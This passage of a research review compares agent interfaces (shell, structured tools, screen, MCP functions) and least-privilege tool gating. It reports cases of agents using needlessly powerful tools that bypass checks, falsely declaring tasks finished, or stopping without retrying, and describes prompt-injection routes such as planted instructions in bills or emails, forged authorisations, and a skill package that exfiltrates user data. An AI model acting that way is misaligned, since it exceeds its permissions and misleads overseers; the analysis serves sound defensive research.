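| Kimi K2.5 | 0.266 | 0.280 | 0.249 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.252 | 0.283 | 0.252 |

A model can become more consistent without solving more on average. If it solves each of two tasks in five of ten attempts, its average success rate is 50% and its pass^9 is zero. If it always solves one task and never solves the other, the average is still 50%, but pass^9 rises to 50%. Structured tools moved Qwen's results toward the second pattern.

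Qwen's nearly fivefold gain rests on few tasks, since the number of issues it solved reliably rose from about one to about six out of 65. However, the gain does not seem to be due to chance in the particular runs. With 30 attempts per issue instead of ten, pass^9 was 0.027 with the shell and 0.087 with structured tools. On further issues from SWE-bench Verified, structured tools raised pass^5 by 15.6 points for Qwen and 4.4 for Kimi.

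Xu and colleagues think structured tools help because they prevent slips. With only a shell, Qwen made 3.1 errors per run when interacting with the environment, while the two stronger models made about half an error. Structured tools reduced Qwen's broken edits from 1.64 per run to 0.19 and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. Errors such as wrong file paths became more common, perhaps because the structured tools reported mistakes that the shell had not flagged. The researchers did not directly test whether fewer slips make results more consistent, but the pattern fits the idea that error-prone agents gain most from an interface that leaves less room for error. SWE-agent's advantage in 2024 may have had the same cause, though its special commands also raised the average success rate.

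Agents used the fewest steps and tokens with Python. The paper's headline figures are 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens than with the shell. The step figure looks like the best case, since the average reductions for the three models work out at about 40%, 28% and 31%. As with Codex, the agents did more in each step and so sent their growing history to the model fewer times. For Qwen, though, Python was also the least consistent design, with a pass^9 close to zero.

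Structured tools also cut Qwen's steps by a third, but they raised input tokens by 20% for the two stronger models. Those models already combined several operations in one shell command, and the structured tools split that work into separate steps. The remaining designs had less effect. The plain-English search led the agents to more of the relevant files but also to more irrelevant ones, and it had little effect on the variety of their final patches. The tools for hypotheses and notes changed little because the models mostly used them to write down reasoning they would have produced anyway.

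### A general tool that agents use badly

A shell can replace other tools with little loss in performance because current models are good at writing commands. A mouse and keyboard are also a general-purpose tool, but agents have used them far less well. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested agents in VSCode, a popular code editor, on 15 kinds of task, from fixing bugs to rebuilding a web page from a picture. Everything in the editor is available through the screen, including its search, debugger and terminal, so in principle an agent with only a mouse and keyboard can do whatever an agent with a shell can do.

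The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 22.9% when it had only the screen (22.3% in the paper's detailed results). It scored 50.7% when it also had functions for editing files and running shell commands. In mini-SWE-agent, which has no screen to operate, it scored 48.8%, so nearly all of the gain came from the text-based tools.

The agents had only 20 steps per task, which could have put the slower interface at a disadvantage. In a rerun with 250 steps, the screen-only agent averaged 18.3% across three sets of SWE-bench tasks, and the agent with the extra functions averaged 43.3%. These averages cover only 60 tasks, but they make it unlikely that the step limit explains the gap.

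Many of the failures had nothing to do with programming skill. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved every task with the file functions but only 17% through the screen. Agents clicked in the wrong place, misread the display or could not repair a wrong indentation. In a manual check of sample runs, 95% of GPT-4o's runs and 20% of Claude Sonnet 4's contained at least one such visual error. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text reverses them.) Claude Sonnet 4 failed far more than 20% of the tasks, so visual errors cannot explain most of its failures.

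Another cause was that agents overlooked useful features of the editor. Claude solved one of four refactoring tasks without a hint and three when the prompt pointed out the relevant feature. Four tasks are too few to prove much, but they illustrate how agents can fail to benefit from an action that is available to them.

The results are also becoming outdated. In the seven months between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the screen-only score rose from 10.5% to 22.9%, and the gain from adding text functions shrank from 35.0 points to 27.8. Frontier models have since passed the human score on OSWorld-Verified, so the gain is probably much smaller for current models.

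### Fewer tools and less reach

In these comparisons, removing an agent's specialized tools barely lowers its performance because it can still do almost everything through the shell. Claude Code's tools for reading, searching and creating files all have simple shell equivalents, and Yang, Yu and Desell consider only its editing tool awkward to reproduce.

Limiting an agent to one general tool adds almost no security, for the same reason. In that experiment, both agents ran with their approval prompts and sandboxes (protective limits on what a program can touch) switched off, and with a single tool they could still delete or overwrite files. Removing other tools therefore does little to contain an agent that still has a shell. The AgentDojo defence of picking tools in advance can't narrow the agent's access when the only tool is a shell, because the agent gets either everything or nothing.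 A single tool may also make human review harder, since one script can contain a dozen operations that would otherwise be separate calls. It does give the developer one place to impose limits, such as blocking the network or making a folder read-only, which restrict what the agent can do without changing its list of tools.

An agent that can write and run code can also make new tools. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) describes a system in which one agent studies other agents' attempts at practice tasks and writes new software interfaces for those agents to use. With these interfaces, the open model Qwen3.8-27B completed 21.3% of the tasks in the second version of OSWorld, 3.8 times its score with fixed interfaces. This is further evidence that a good interface can greatly help a modest model. It also suggests that if a developer removes a convenient tool but leaves a way to run code, the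 agent may build a substitute.

Restricting agents to the screen in *Programming with Pixels* greatly reduced their performance without placing a lasting limit on what they could do. The interface gave them enough access, but they lacked the skill to use it, so a better model could do what they could not. By contrast, an agent with only a few calendar functions and no shell cannot open an attachment, however much the model improves.

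None of these studies was designed to measure how much worse a coding agent performs when it can see or do less, but the 2024 experiments give a rough hint. In one baseline, GPT-4 Turbo received a selection of files and had to write its fix immediately, with no shell. It solved 2.7% of the tasks, compared with 11.0% for the shell agent that had a worked example. But that baseline removed several things at once, including the chance to look for other files, run code and try again. Careful design can make up for some of these limits. *SWE-MILE* (2026) notes that Agentless, which takes a model through a fixed sequence of locating, repairing and validating, achieves competitive results without an open-ended agent loop. It also describes RepairAgent, which allows different tools at different stages of a repair, but doesn't measure how that restriction affects performance.

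Withholding information can substantially lower an agent's performance even when it keeps the shell. When Aggarwal and Welleck gave mini-SWE-agent no images, its average score fell from 48.8% to 40.0%. On the task of reproducing a chart from a picture, which the agent could no longer see, its score dropped from 80% to 8%.

A direct test would keep the model and the shell but remove one capability at a time, such as network access, permission to install software or the ability to run tests. The results would depend heavily on the benchmark. Most SWE-bench tasks need only the project's own files and tests, so an agent without network access might do just as well on them even though it couldn't deploy a website or update a library. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine coding with computer use, could show losses that don't appear in code repair tasks.

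## What is lost when an agent may call listed functions but not use the screen?

An agent with a list of functions can do only what somebody has written a function for, unlike an agent with a shell. In *MCPWorld*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an agent in ten desktop applications. It completed 75% of tasks with the screen, a shell and the functions, and 53% with the functions alone. Missing functions probably explain most of that gap.

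### Two ways to operate an application

An agent can operate an application through MCP instead of clicking and typing on the screen. A server program publishes a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The agent sends a structured request, and the server carries it out inside the application and returns the result as text. In an example from *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), installing an extension in VSCode takes at least four actions on the screen but only one function call.

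A function list usually covers only part of what an application's menus offer, but it is easier to govern than screen access. Each call specifies the operation and its target, so a developer can log it, require approval for it, or block one function and leave the rest available. A click at certain pixel coordinates might save a file or delete it, depending on what is on the screen. The function list loses this advantage if it includes a function that runs arbitrary code.

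### Success with the screen, with functions and with both

Yan and colleagues wrote 201 tasks for ten open-source applications, including VSCode, the 3D modelling program Blender and the flashcard program Anki. Because the applications are open source, the researchers could place checks inside their code. A task therefore counts as done when the application reaches the right internal state, whichever interface the agent used.

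The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and attempted each task three times with each interface. The interface that the paper calls "GUI-only" included a shell as well as the mouse, keyboard and screenshots. The results therefore compare a function list with a very general interface. An agent confined to the screen might have done worse, as coding agents do. The table groups the tasks by the number of steps a person needs on the screen.

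| Steps for a person | Tasks | Screen and shell | Functions only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 73 | 90.4% | 63.0% | 90.4% |
| 5 to 10 | 83 | 72.3% | 51.8% | 74.7% |
| More than 10 | 45 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| All tasks | 201 | 70.65% | 53.23% | 75.12% |

The agent scores 21.9 points lower with only functions than with the fullest interface, and 17.4 points lower than with the screen and shell. Retention can't be calculated without results for each task, but it is at most 71%, because the agent solved 107 tasks with functions and 151 with the fullest interface.

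The loss shrinks as tasks get longer, from 27 points on the shortest to 11 on the longest. On the longest tasks, agents completed 18 with the functions and 16 with the screen and shell, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, the shrinking loss fits the argument that an error-prone agent benefits from making fewer decisions.

The 300-second time limit also favoured the agent with functions, which never ran out of time. The agent with the screen and shell ran out on 11 tasks. If it had completed all 11 with more time, it would have scored 76%, and its lead would have been 23 points instead of 17.

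### Missing functions and misused ones

Yan and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. The task counts below correspond to their percentages, but the totals differ by one or two from the number of failures implied by the success rates.

| Cause of failure | Screen and shell | Functions only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suitable function | 0 | 46 | 2 |
| Incompatible or poorly described function | 0 | 4 | 1 |
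| Faulty reasoning | 43 | 45 | 41 |
| Misplaced click or overlooked screen element | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Out of time | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With functions alone, the agent failed about as often because a function was missing as because it reasoned badly. A better model could avoid some of the 45 reasoning failures, but it still couldn't call a missing function. The reasoning failures include misuse of functions, such as choosing the wrong one or passing the wrong arguments, and mistakes unrelated to functions. The agent made almost as many reasoning errors when it had the screen and shell, so misuse of functions probably accounts for only part of the 45.

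### Coverage decides most of the loss

Coverage is the share of tasks that an agent could complete using only the functions on its list. Write c for coverage. The capability cost of removing everything else then has two parts:

capability cost = (1 − c) × q + c × (p_full − p_list)

Here q is the agent's success rate with the full interface on tasks that the list can't express. On tasks that the list can express, p_full is the success rate with the full interface and p_list is the rate with the list alone. The first part is the loss from missing functions. The second is the loss from making the agent use functions instead of whatever means it prefers, and it can be negative if functions prevent errors.

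In MCPWorld, 46 of the 201 tasks failed because the agent lacked a function it needed, so the list covered about 155 tasks, or 77%. The agent solved 107 of those 155, so p_list is 69%. Multiplying 77% by 69% gives the overall score of 53%.

The paper doesn't give the full interface's results separately for covered and uncovered tasks. If the agent did equally well on both with the full interface, at 75.1%, it would have solved about 35 of the 46 uncovered tasks, and missing functions would account for 17.2 of the 21.9 points lost. The other 4.7 points would come from covered tasks, of which the agent would have solved about 116 with the full interface, compared with the 107 it solved with functions alone. If the uncovered tasks were harder than average and the agent solved only half of them with the full interface, missing functions would account for 11.4 points, just over half of the loss.

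Progress in models won't necessarily reduce this loss. A much better model that solved 95% of the tasks its interface allows would score 73% with the same function list, 22 points less than with the full interface. An agent that never made a mistake would score 77% with functions and 100% with the full interface. The 77% may be too high, because some of the tasks that failed through bad reasoning may also have lacked a function. Replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a newer model should therefore help more with the reasoning failures than with the 46 tasks that had no suitable function.

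The choice of applications also affects coverage. Yan and colleagues picked only programs that already had an MCP server. The test by Jia and colleagues adds functions to OSWorld, but none specific to the image editor GIMP or the mail program Thunderbird. A user who needs those programs gets little from a function list, even if its average coverage is good.

Jia and colleagues judged that at least one function would speed up 250 of their 361 tasks, or 69%. This is a looser measure than coverage, because a task counts even if a function helps with only one step and the agent needs the mouse for the rest. The figure may also be higher than it would be for tasks outside the benchmark. To make some of the functions, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 write code to solve each benchmark task, and then packaged 72 of the working solutions. Human reviewers removed those that suited only a single task,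 but the remaining functions probably still fit the benchmark better than other work.

Adding functions lets an agent complete more tasks, but it also loosens the limits on what the agent can do. If every menu item became a function, the agent could do almost everything it could do with the screen, but the list would no longer restrict it much. It is a separate question whether a developer can instead supply only the functions that the current task needs.

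### Adding functions to the screen

Jia and colleagues did not test functions alone. They compared screen-only agents with agents that could also call 158 functions, and so measured what an agent loses when a developer withholds functions. With a limit of 50 steps, averaged over three runs, all seven systems did better with functions:

| System | Screen only | Screen and functions | Change (points) |
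|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | +12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | +13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | +5.3 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | +4.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | +3.2 |
| Agent-S2.5 | 47.1% | 49.5% | +2.4 |

o3 and Gemini, which were poor at using the screen but good at calling functions, gained the most. Qwen2.5-VL was poor at both and gained almost nothing. The systems that already used the screen well gained two to five points. Most of them also needed fewer steps, with Claude's average falling from 24.7 to 20.1.

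Gemini scored lower when it was offered more functions at once, because the right one was harder to find. The agents normally received only the functions for the application they were using. When Gemini received all 158, its score under a 15-step limit fell from 20.5% to 15.5%, and the whole drop was on tasks where functions were useful.

The paper's abstract reports that even the strongest models have a tool invocation rate of only 36.3%. A task counts towards this rate only if the agent succeeds and also makes the right choice, which means calling a function where one is useful and avoiding functions elsewhere. Later work misreads the rate as the share of tasks on which the models call functions. Claude solved 43.3% of the tasks, so its rate could not have exceeded 43.3%. On the tasks where functions were useful, it called one in 83% of its successful runs.

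Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolCUA*, conclude, on the contrary, that agents given both interfaces often become confused. In their comparison, all five existing models did worse when given functions as well as the screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell by 13.5 points, the specialised model EvoCUA-32B by 12.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet by 4.2.

These three drops are not reliable, because Hu and colleagues ran only the tests with functions and took the screen-only scores from runs published by the OSWorld project. For Claude 4 Sonnet, their score with functions is 43.5%, nearly the same as the 43.3% in OSWorld-MCP, but their screen-only score is 47.7%, compared with 40.1% in OSWorld-MCP. Part of that gap may come from leaving out tasks that can't be completed, but the most likely cause is a better harness in the published runs. For the other two models, both from the Qwen family, Hu and colleagues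 ran both the screen-only tests and the tests with functions, and found smaller drops of 0.8 and 3.0 points.

### Why agents leave useful functions unused

A more careful experiment shows that the same functions can help one model and harm another. *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, one that writes out its reasoning before acting and one that doesn't. Both used the same harness and functions on 309 OSWorld-MCP tasks, with five runs each. Adding functions raised the reasoning model's score from 30.5% to 34.5% and lowered the other model's from 25.4% to 19.5%.

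Functions could have helped on 230 tasks, but the reasoning model called one on only 55 and the non-reasoning model on 32. In the video player VLC, 16 of the 17 tasks had a useful function, but neither model called any. The non-reasoning model sometimes invented function names, and it wrongly declared a third of all tasks finished, compared with about a fifth for the reasoning model.

Much of the change in scores came from applications in which the models called no functions. Calculations from the scores for each application put about 45% of the reasoning model's gain in four applications where it called none, and about three-quarters of the non-reasoning model's loss in applications where it called none. The non-reasoning model's spreadsheet score, for example, fell from 17.0% to 7.2% although it called no spreadsheet functions. Fan and colleagues attribute the changes in the four applications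 where neither model called functions to the altered prompt and ordinary variation between runs. A long list of functions in the prompt can evidently disrupt an agent's work even if the agent does not use it.

The researchers then tried to make the reasoning model call functions more often by rewarding each new call that ran without an error. The share of spreadsheet tasks on which it used a function rose from 3% to 33% within 23 training steps, but its accuracy on tasks outside the training set did not improve. Nearly all the calls ran, but many achieved nothing. None of 23 find-and-replace calls or 16 format conversions had the intended effect, and the server could report success even when a search pattern matched no text. An agent that can't see the screen would have particular trouble noticing such a failure, since the server's message may be its only evidence.

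Training a model on examples of function calls seems to work better than rewarding it for making them. Hu and colleagues took 10,000 recordings of screen use and had a large model rewrite parts of them as function calls. They trained another 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the results, then let it practise, with rewards for success, short solutions and appropriate use of functions. The trained model, ToolCUA, scored 42.9% with the screen alone, up from 29.0% before training, and 46.8% with functions as well, up from 28.2%. When the researchers skipped the rewritten recordings and used only practice, the model hardly ever called a function.

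Most of ToolCUA's improvement therefore came from better use of the screen, and learning to use functions added about four points. Some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with the test, because 141 of the 339 practice tasks came directly from OSWorld. On 107 tasks in unfamiliar Windows applications, functions raised ToolCUA's score less, from 37.7% to 40.5%, and the original model again did slightly worse with functions than without them.

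Given these results, a small gain from adding functions to an agent that uses the screen doesn't show how well the agent would perform with functions alone. The gain may be small because the agent ignores most of the functions when it has a screen. Without one, it has to use them, and its success depends on whether they cover the actions the task requires and whether it understands what each one does.

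### Combining the screen with a command line

Some developers avoid the coverage problem by giving the agent a shell as well as the screen. Alibaba's MAI-UI Team (2026), in *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, describes a 27-billion-parameter model trained to switch between the two. At each step it receives a screenshot and the output of any command it has just run, including error messages. It can click, type, drag, run a shell command or call an outside service, and it can send several actions in one batch if it doesn't need to see the result of each.

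In one of the report's examples, the agent has to find a particular photo among many. Opening each file on the screen would take many clicks, so the agent runs a script that combines all the candidates into a single image, looks at it once, and goes back to using the mouse to edit the presentation that needs the photo. A list of functions would allow this only if its designer had included one for combining images.

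The company reports that Qwen-UI-Agent scored 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified, behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. On the longer workflows of OSWorld 2.0, it fully completed 13.9% of tasks, compared with 20.6% for Opus 4.8 and 13.0% for GPT-5.5. Shell commands made up 40.7% of its actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55.1% on OSWorld 2.0.

Those shares show that the model relies heavily on the command line, but not how many tasks it would fail without one. The scores depend on the model, its training and its interface together. OSWorld also suits this design because Epoch AI estimates that scripts can replace much of the screen use in a large minority of its tasks. The same model completed 82.1% of 117 phone tasks that test screen use alone, so it can still do many tasks without a shell.

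An agent that has a screen and a shell as well as a function list can do nearly anything the user can, so the list no longer limits its actions, which was its main advantage. As a safeguard, the MAI-UI Team gives its agent an action for asking the user, which it should take before it makes a payment or handles sensitive data. Leaving out a payment function would always stop the agent from paying, whereas this safeguard works only if the model recognises that it should ask.

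## Can tools be withheld task by task without losing the task?

A developer can give an agent only the tools or actions its current task needs. In the most favourable test so far, such limits stopped most unnecessary actions, and agents still completed every legitimate task. But the tasks were generated for that test, and the approach is harder to apply when an agent discovers halfway through a task that it needs another tool.

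### A fixed list or a list for each task

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the rule of least privilege in 1975 for computer programs, which mostly do the same job every time they run, but an agent's job changes with each request. Suppose an office agent summarises mail, books meetings and deletes old events. A fixed tool list that covers all three jobs has to include the delete function, so the agent holds it even while reading a stranger's email. If the developer removes the function, the agent can't delete old events. With a separate list for each task, the agent gets the delete function only when the user asks for a deletion.

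In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call an individual sensitive action, such as sending data out or running a command, over-privileged if the user's request does not authorise it or if the task can be completed without it. To test the second condition, they rerun the task with the action disabled and compare the results. In one of their examples, an agent that examines software projects can upload its report to an outside server. The upload is legitimate if the user asked for the report to be shared but over-privileged if the user wanted a local summary, so a fixed list of permitted actions would be wrong for one of these requests.

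Wu and colleagues applied this test to Agent Skills, packages of written instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. One package, which charts the user's working hours, also tells the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and command history to transmit. Their system found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 published packages, or about 10%.

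They then compared two remedies on 95 packages. The first removed or disabled every offending action. The second rewrote the package so that each offending action ran only when the request called for it. Under the first remedy, agents completed 144 of 249 legitimate tasks, a loss of 42%, because an action that is unnecessary for one task is often essential to another. Under the second, they completed all 249, although the output matched the original on only 236. The second remedy also reduced over-privileged actions from 472 to 54.

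Removal is the stronger safeguard, however, because the condition is a written instruction that the model can fail to follow, as it did in some of the 54 remaining cases. The perfect completion score may also be too favourable, because the 249 test tasks appear to come from the same set that the system uses to derive its conditions, which a language model generated for each package. A real user's request could involve a situation that the conditions don't cover.

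### Choosing the tools in advance

Hiding a tool is a firmer limit than a written condition, but it requires a forecast of what the task will need. The full procedure has four steps:

1. A model reads the user's request before it sees any outside data.
2. It predicts which tools the task will need.
3. The harness gives the agent those tools and hides the rest.
4. If the agent turns out to need another tool, it asks for it and gives a reason, and the user or a separate check decides.

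AgentDojo's tool-selection defence, from 2024, is an early version of the first three steps. Forecasting which tools a task needs is easy when the request makes clear what the agent has to do. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to invite Dora to Slack and says that her email address is on her website, so the agent has to read a web page and send an invitation. The forecast would fail if the website told visitors to get the address from her assistant, because nothing in the request suggests a tool for messaging him. The forecast has more chances to fail in longer tasks, and some in AgentDojo take up to 18 tool calls. Even a correct forecast doesn't protect the agent when the attack needs the same tools as the task, for example when a bill that the agent has to pay contains a hidden instruction to send money elsewhere.

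The 2024 results are a poor guide to how much the defence would reduce performance today. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the models of the time solved fewer than 66% of the tasks with every tool available and no attack. Many failures therefore had nothing to do with missing tools, and a stronger model might be better at predicting which tools it will need and at using the ones it gets.

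In some settings, newer models still predict poorly what access a task will need. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites AuthBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can set the right permissions for a coding task before it starts. Frontier models left out access the task needed and granted access it didn't. Granting more access would fix the first error but worsen the second.

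Small errors add up when a task needs several tools. If a selector has a 95% chance of selecting each required tool, independently of the others, it selects all the tools for a five-tool task only 77% of the time. If the agent notices the gap and obtains the missing tools in half of the remaining cases, the fourth step raises the share of tasks on which it has all the tools it needs to 89%.

An attacker can also exploit the fourth step. If the attacker writes in an email that the agent needs the forwarding function to open the agenda, the agent may repeat this as its reason for requesting the function. The decision to grant the request therefore has to rest on something the attacker can't write, such as the user's original request or a direct confirmation. A planner that never reads tool outputs can't be misled this way, but it also can't learn from them that a tool is missing.

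### Releasing tools as the task proceeds

A developer can also have the harness choose the agent's tools again at every step. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call their version Risk-Aware Causal Gating. The developer first describes what each tool requires, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it needs. At each step, a planning program searches for a sequence of tools that leads to the goal and shows the agent only the tools for the next step.

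If the next tool is risky and nobody has authorised it, the program hides it and offers a step that can supply the authorisation, such as confirming the recipient of an email. If there is no such step, it asks the user for help. For a request to answer Dana's email about the budget, the agent first gets tools to find the message, read it and draft a reply. The sending tool appears only at the end, and it doesn't appear at all if the request is to summarise the email.

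The planner prefers the sequence with the lowest score, where

score = number of calls + λ × total risk.

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The developer sets λ to reflect how much extra work is worth doing to avoid risk. Suppose one high-risk call would finish a task that otherwise takes four low-risk calls. The single call scores 1 + 4λ and the four calls score 4, so the planner chooses the four low-risk calls once λ exceeds 0.75.

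In Iyer and Babu's tests, raising λ improved task success without reducing safety, although they present it as a way to trade one against the other. Agents completed 89% of the 182 test tasks when λ was 0.5 or less and all of them when it was 1 or more, and the program never showed an unauthorised risky tool at any setting. The failures at low values correspond to the 20 tasks that the researchers built around a dangerous shortcut. The planner chose the shortcut, the authorisation rule then blocked it, and the task failed.

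The method did greatly reduce the agent's access to risky tools. An agent shown all 100 tools could see 26 risky ones at every step, compared with an average of 0.18 under the method's default setting. In tests with planted instructions, a program that obeyed every instruction it could carry out made the attacker's call every time when it had all the tools. Under gating, neither that program nor any of seven commercial and open models made the call. But when Iyer and Babu let the planted text forge an authorisation, the attack succeeded in 25% of trials, the same rate as for a similar method that ignores risk.

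We can learn little from these tests about the drawbacks of withholding tools in practice. The program in the main test also completed every task with all 100 tools visible, so a shorter list could not have improved its score. The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers wrote the tool descriptions themselves. Some of their authorisation rules are also weak. For example, reading an email counts as approval to delete it. An office that wanted real approval would have to ask the user, which would take time and attention that the benchmark doesn't measure.

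### When a shorter list raises success

Withholding tools can also help an agent choose correctly among the rest. In the test by Jia and colleagues, the longer list of functions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 20.5% to 15.5%.

Whether a shorter list helps overall depends on how often the selector leaves out something essential. Let r be the share of tasks for which the short list contains every tool needed. Let p_short be the agent's success rate on those tasks, and p_long its success rate on all tasks with the full list. If the agent fails whenever a tool is missing, the short list improves performance when

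r × p_short > p_long.

With Gemini's two scores, r would have to exceed 15.5/20.5, or 76%. The selector that correctly predicts each of five tools with 95% probability would barely exceed that threshold. The true threshold was probably lower, because Gemini could also use the screen and so would not always have failed a task when a function was missing. For a model that handles long lists well, p_long is close to p_short, so the selector has to be nearly perfect.

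Shorter lists also save money. Iyer and Babu estimate that the full list of 100 tools takes about 29,900 tokens per task and their gated list about 1,350. These counts are simulated and leave out the cost of writing and maintaining the tool descriptions. With real models, gating used about 17% more tokens than the similar method that ignores risk, because the agents sometimes needed an extra step to obtain authorisation.

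The wording of tool descriptions can matter as well as their number. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a typical response time to every tool description and a sentence to the prompt explaining it. Response times had no bearing on which tool was appropriate, yet DeepSeek-v3.2 switched to a needlessly powerful tool too early in 30.7% of scenarios, up from 18.6%. Part of the increase occurred because the model much less often gave up without calling any tool.

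### Do models choose the weaker tool when they are free to choose?

Developers would have less need to withhold tools if agents reliably chose the least powerful one that worked. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers six tools that can each complete the task, three with ordinary permissions and three with needlessly broad ones. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company records. It can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, which bypasses the usual checks.

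The ordinary tools return a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the first time the agent calls them. The benchmark counts a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Most of these choices follow an error. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 scenarios, switched to one after trying a single ordinary tool in 13, and switched after trying two ordinary tools in 35. Parkinson and colleagues also tested three small models without tool errors. Two of them, both Qwen models, used a powerful tool in 6% to 8% of scenarios, compared with premature use in 57% to 63% when errors occurred. An agent that behaves well in a demonstration without errors may therefore misuse its tools when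 a service becomes unreliable.

General safety training does not reliably teach models to avoid tools with more privileges than a harmless task needs, which is a different skill from refusing harmful requests. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches models to refuse such requests. It reduced one model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the same model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

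Parkinson and colleagues told eight models how powerful each tool was by adding a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to its description. In some runs, they also instructed the model to use the least privilege necessary. Labels alone reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. The labels clearly helped six models, but with four of those they mostly delayed the premature use. The agent tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, although a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked.

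Labels and the instruction together had a larger effect, shown here for five of the models. Each cell lists the rate with neither, then the rate with both.

| Model | Powerful tool used prematurely | Powerful tool used at any point | Completed without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 63.4% → 6.8% | 87.7% → 67.5% | 11.8% → 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% → 0.9% | 62.9% → 51.3% | 3.9% → 30.7% |
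| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% → 2.9% | 77.2% → 39.3% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 0.0% | 16.0% → 2.4% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% → 0.9% | 7.9% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

The last column is the best guide to what would happen if a developer hid the powerful tools. The ordinary tools can complete all of these tasks, but many agents would have to change their behaviour to succeed with them. With all six tools and no extra guidance, Qwen3.5-397B completed 96% of scenarios, but only 18.8% without using a powerful tool. Nobody has tested whether it would retry the ordinary tools if it had no others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it usually stopped and reported the errors instead of trying again, and completed only 19.9% of scenarios. The instruction alone raised this to 32.0%, perhaps because it also told the model to retry.

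### Training models to use less authority

Tu and Tu tried to build this restraint into the model itself. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 1,500 tasks with a terminal and MCP tools. The model could see all the tools. A separate program scored each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority, such as changing data, contacting outside services and reading secrets. Every task had a limit for each kind. If z is the highest level the agent reached and z_req the level that is sufficient for the task, the excess is

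max(z − z_req, 0).

The training rewarded the model for completing the task and supporting its answer with evidence. It penalised the model for doing more than the task called for, such as editing the code when asked only to read a bug report and suggest a fix.

On 500 held-out tasks, attempted several times each, the share of attempts that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.4% before training to 98.5% after it. Most of this gain came from better task performance. The overall success rate, including successes with excess authority, rose from 68.9% to 99.3%, while the share of attempts that succeeded with excess authority fell only from 4.6% to 0.8%. The model used less authority and succeeded more often, but it had also practised the kinds of task on which Tu and Tu tested it. They reported the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, that run reached 97.6% and the other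 two about 86%.

The restraint did not carry over to ToolPrivBench at first. The model made over-privileged choices in 45.2% of scenarios before training and 45.0% after it. Tu and Tu then trained it on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, and the rate fell to 38.1%. When they also instructed the model to use the least privilege necessary, the rate fell to 26.7%. They still recommend keeping permission checks and sandboxes around a model trained this way.

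## What is lost when an agent must act through a library of skills?

In robot tests, models did better when restricted to a library of ready-made skills than when given the basic actions that make up those skills. With feedback after each attempt, however, a strong model did equally well without the skills. A library can still rule out tasks that its designer did not foresee.

### One call unfolded

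Suppose a robot has to pick up a red cube. An agent with a skill library can call sample_grasp_pose("red cube") and receive a position and angle for the gripper. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, built a robot benchmark in which such a call replaces roughly four operations:

1. The camera takes a colour image and a depth image, which records how far away each point is.
2. SAM 3, a model that outlines objects from a text description, marks the pixels that belong to the red cube.
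3. Contact-GraspNet, a grasp planner, proposes several grips and gives each a confidence score.
4. The program picks one grip and converts it from the camera's coordinates to the room's.

Another skill, goto_pose, calculates the joint angles that bring the gripper to that position and moves the arm. An agent that works with primitives writes these steps itself and can change any of them, while one that has only the skills receives the finished grip, even if SAM 3 has outlined the wrong object.

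SayCan, a robot system from 2022, had a language model choose each action from a fixed list of trained skills, and weighted each choice by an estimate of whether the skill would work at that moment. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou et al., 2026) describes Code as Policies (2023), in which the model wrote a program that combined perception and control functions with loops and conditions. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, added its successful programs to a library as it played and reused them.

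A skill library restricts an agent only if it replaces the primitive actions, because an agent with both can ignore the skills. An agent with only the skills loses every behaviour that no combination of them can produce. An agent that can write its own skills, as Voyager could, needs primitive actions or code to write them with, so it can add skills that the library lacks.

### Skills in place of primitives

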